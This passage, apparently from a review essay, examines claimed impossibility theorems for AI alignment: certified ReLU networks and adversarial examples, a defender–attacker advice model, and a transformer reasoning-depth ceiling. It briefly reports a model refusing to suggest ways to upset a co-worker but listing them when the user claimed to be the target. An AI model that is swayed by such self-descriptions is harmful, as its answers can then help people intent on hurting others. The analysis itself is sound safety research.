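Yao would answer that the *useful* members are all dangerous. A theorem in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) counts against this. For any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates the function and is easy to check, because interval bound propagation gives the network's range of outputs almost exactly for any box of inputs. The paper also gives an example of two networks that compute the same function, with outputs between 0 and 1 on the inputs in question. Interval bound propagation confirms this range for one network, but for the other it can only show that the outputs lie between 0 and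 1.5. So if a task calls for stable behaviour, there is a stable network that people can check.

That network may be enormous, and training may not find it. When Baader and colleagues wrote, the best network of this kind correctly classified 49 per cent of a standard set of small photographs, and was provably stable against small changes on 32 per cent. Ordinary networks classified more than 95 per cent correctly. That gap was a real engineering problem, but it does not show that safe networks are impossible.

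Yao tries to connect the argument to trained networks through adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Yao takes them as proof that real tasks are catastrophic, but they suggest the opposite. If a picture of a cat still looks like a cat after the change, the right answer is still "cat", so the network is unstable and the task is not.

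The other steps have problems too. Yao bases the first on a theorem by Hassler Whitney, but Whitney showed that for typical smooth maps from one surface to another, the singular points form only curves and isolated points, like the folds in a cloth. For ReLU networks, Yao counts every place where a unit switches on or off as a catastrophe, although the output doesn't jump there and only its slope changes. In one example, Yao calculates that the largest safe network has a size of about 0.00003, so even a single unit would be unsafe. The formula behind this figure wrongly makes smaller disturbances more likely to cause a catastrophe than larger ones.

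Near the end, Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe in practice, and that networks can be useful even if some inputs cause unpredictable behaviour. That may well be true of current models, but it would not rule out the research programmes. For example, an unreliable AI can still help with verification by finding a proof that a simple program then checks.

### A narrower theorem about helping and harming

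In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study the more limited question of whether an AI can help people with good intentions without also helping people with bad ones. They found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a co-worker unhappy. But it listed such tactics for a user who claimed to be the target and wanted to prepare, which someone planning to upset a co-worker could also claim.

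Their model has a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives advice. The defender's gain is always the attacker's loss. They prove that the AI cannot have all three of these properties:

- it always gives the defender enough information to work out the best strategy
- in at least one game, it does not give the attacker enough to do the same
- it gives everyone the same advice, because it can't tell who is asking.

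A small game shows why. A defender guards one of two warehouses and an attacker raids one. A raid costs the defender 2 at the north warehouse and 1 at the south, but nothing if the defender is guarding that warehouse. The defender should guard the north with probability ⅔, because a raid on either warehouse then costs ⅔ on average. The attacker should raid the north with a probability q that makes the defender's two choices equally costly:

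1 − q = 2q, so q = ⅓.

In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which options to mix. The defender's best strategy reveals them, and the attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations like this one.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve such equations and compute anything the defender can. It also excludes the very rare games with certain coincidental ties. The advice matters only if finding the best strategy from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, which theorists believe but have not proved.

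"Harm" here means only that the attacker can work out the best attack. The defender may still be better off with the advice. With the best strategy, the defender in the example loses ⅔ on average whatever the attacker does. Without advice, a defender might guard each warehouse half the time, and an attacker who noticed could raid the north every time, for an average loss of 1.

Mattsson and colleagues also show that an AI that knows more than the players can sometimes help only the defender. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, the defender wins by making the right choice, whatever the attacker does, and in the other two the roles are reversed. Each side wins half the time if the AI reveals nothing or if it reveals every situation. If the AI reveals only the two situations that the defender controls, the defender always wins those and still wins half of the others,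 or 75 per cent overall.

Outside games of pure conflict, a helpful AI can make things worse. In another example, an AI reveals when a defender is strong, because this deters attacks. Attackers then infer from its silence that a defender is weak, and the average defender ends up worse off than with no AI.

The paper suggests several ways to loosen the theorem's assumptions. Developers can vet users, encrypt advice so that only the defender can read it, or have the AI ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer. They can also provide only partial help. Attackers may imitate defenders, so these measures work better when imitation is difficult.

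Großmann cites this theorem as evidence that alignment is not solvable. But the AI in the model already has the right goal and lacks only information about who is asking. A well-meaning locksmith who teaches a public class faces the same problem. The theorem shows a limit on what an aligned system can achieve, but it does not show that alignment is impossible.

### Is every impossibility result a design rule?

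In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) takes the opposite view from Yao: "Every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." For Guo, a limit qualifies if engineers can calculate where it applies, how much they lose by crossing it, and what to do instead.

Guo's main example is a ceiling on how many steps of reasoning a transformer can perform reliably. For a model with L layers and representations of d numbers, the fitted formula is

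2.74 × ln L × √(ln d).

This gives about 27 steps for a model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096. Estimates for 12 models range from 19 to 31, and Guo argues that further training can't raise the ceiling much. The design rule is to let the model reason in words up to the ceiling and hand longer problems to other software.

The 12 models range from GPT-2 to Qwen-2.5, and none is a recent reasoning model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested newer models on a simple task with many steps. Each model had a list of words paired with numbers, and had to look up one word after another and keep a running total of their numbers. In a single turn, DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

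These steps are easy, so the comparison is not exact. Guo also acknowledges that some designs, including the mixture-of-experts design DeepSeek uses, may have a different ceiling. But a ceiling of 19 to 31 steps clearly does not apply to current reasoning models in general. Training also seems to matter more than Guo's argument implies. Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning training made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models still did this, but reasoning models did not.

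The proof has a gap that may explain the mismatch. The proof limits how much information a model's internal state can carry from step to step, but a model that reasons in words can write down its results and reread them. To keep a running total, it needs only the latest figure. Depth is also defined inconsistently. Guo defines it as the number of steps times the number of layers, so a 32-layer model with a ceiling of 27 would fail before finishing its first step. The measurements presumably count only steps.

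Sinha and colleagues give a simpler account of long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of completing a task falls to s after about

ln s / ln p

steps. To succeed half the time on 2,100 steps, it can make a mistake on only about 1 step in 3,000. Halving that error rate doubles the length of task it can manage, so small gains in reliability matter a great deal.

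Guo also recommends checking important reasoning more than once, and this rule does not depend on the ceiling. With a 3 per cent error rate per step, a chain of 12 steps goes wrong 31 per cent of the time. Repeated checks should reduce this to 3.2 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but Guo measured about 4.7 per cent because the answers tended to share mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit how far extra safeguards can reduce rare failures at scale.

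The word "every" is too strong, since Rice's theorem, for example, gives no way to calculate which systems are too hard to check. Guo's approach is still more useful than treating each limit as a reason to give up, but an engineer first has to find out whether the theorem applies to the system.

### The four questions applied

To show that alignment as a whole is impossible, a theorem would have to cover the systems people want to build and rule out every relaxed version of alignment that would be good enough in practice, and none of these results does both.

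| Result | Do real systems meet the assumptions? | Would a relaxation do? | Every case, average or worst? | Unproved conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brcic and Yampolskiy on explicit control | No, unless they must obey every order literally | Yes, people can do without self-contradictory orders | Worst case | No |
| Großmann's second claim | Some do, but developers can choose others | Often, but perhaps not for irreversible harms at scale | Mostly worst case | P ≠ NP for some of the theorems |
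| Yao on universal approximators | No, training does not pick networks at random | Yes, if failures are rare enough for the use | Claimed for every useful network, but not proved | No, but several steps are false |
| Mattsson and colleagues on public advice | Sometimes, when the AI cannot tell users apart | Often, since partial help is still useful | Almost every game, if the AI must always help fully | Yes, for the advice to matter |
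| Guo on reasoning depth | Doubtful for current reasoning models | Yes, models can use tools and check their work | Claimed for every training method | Yes, about how models store information |
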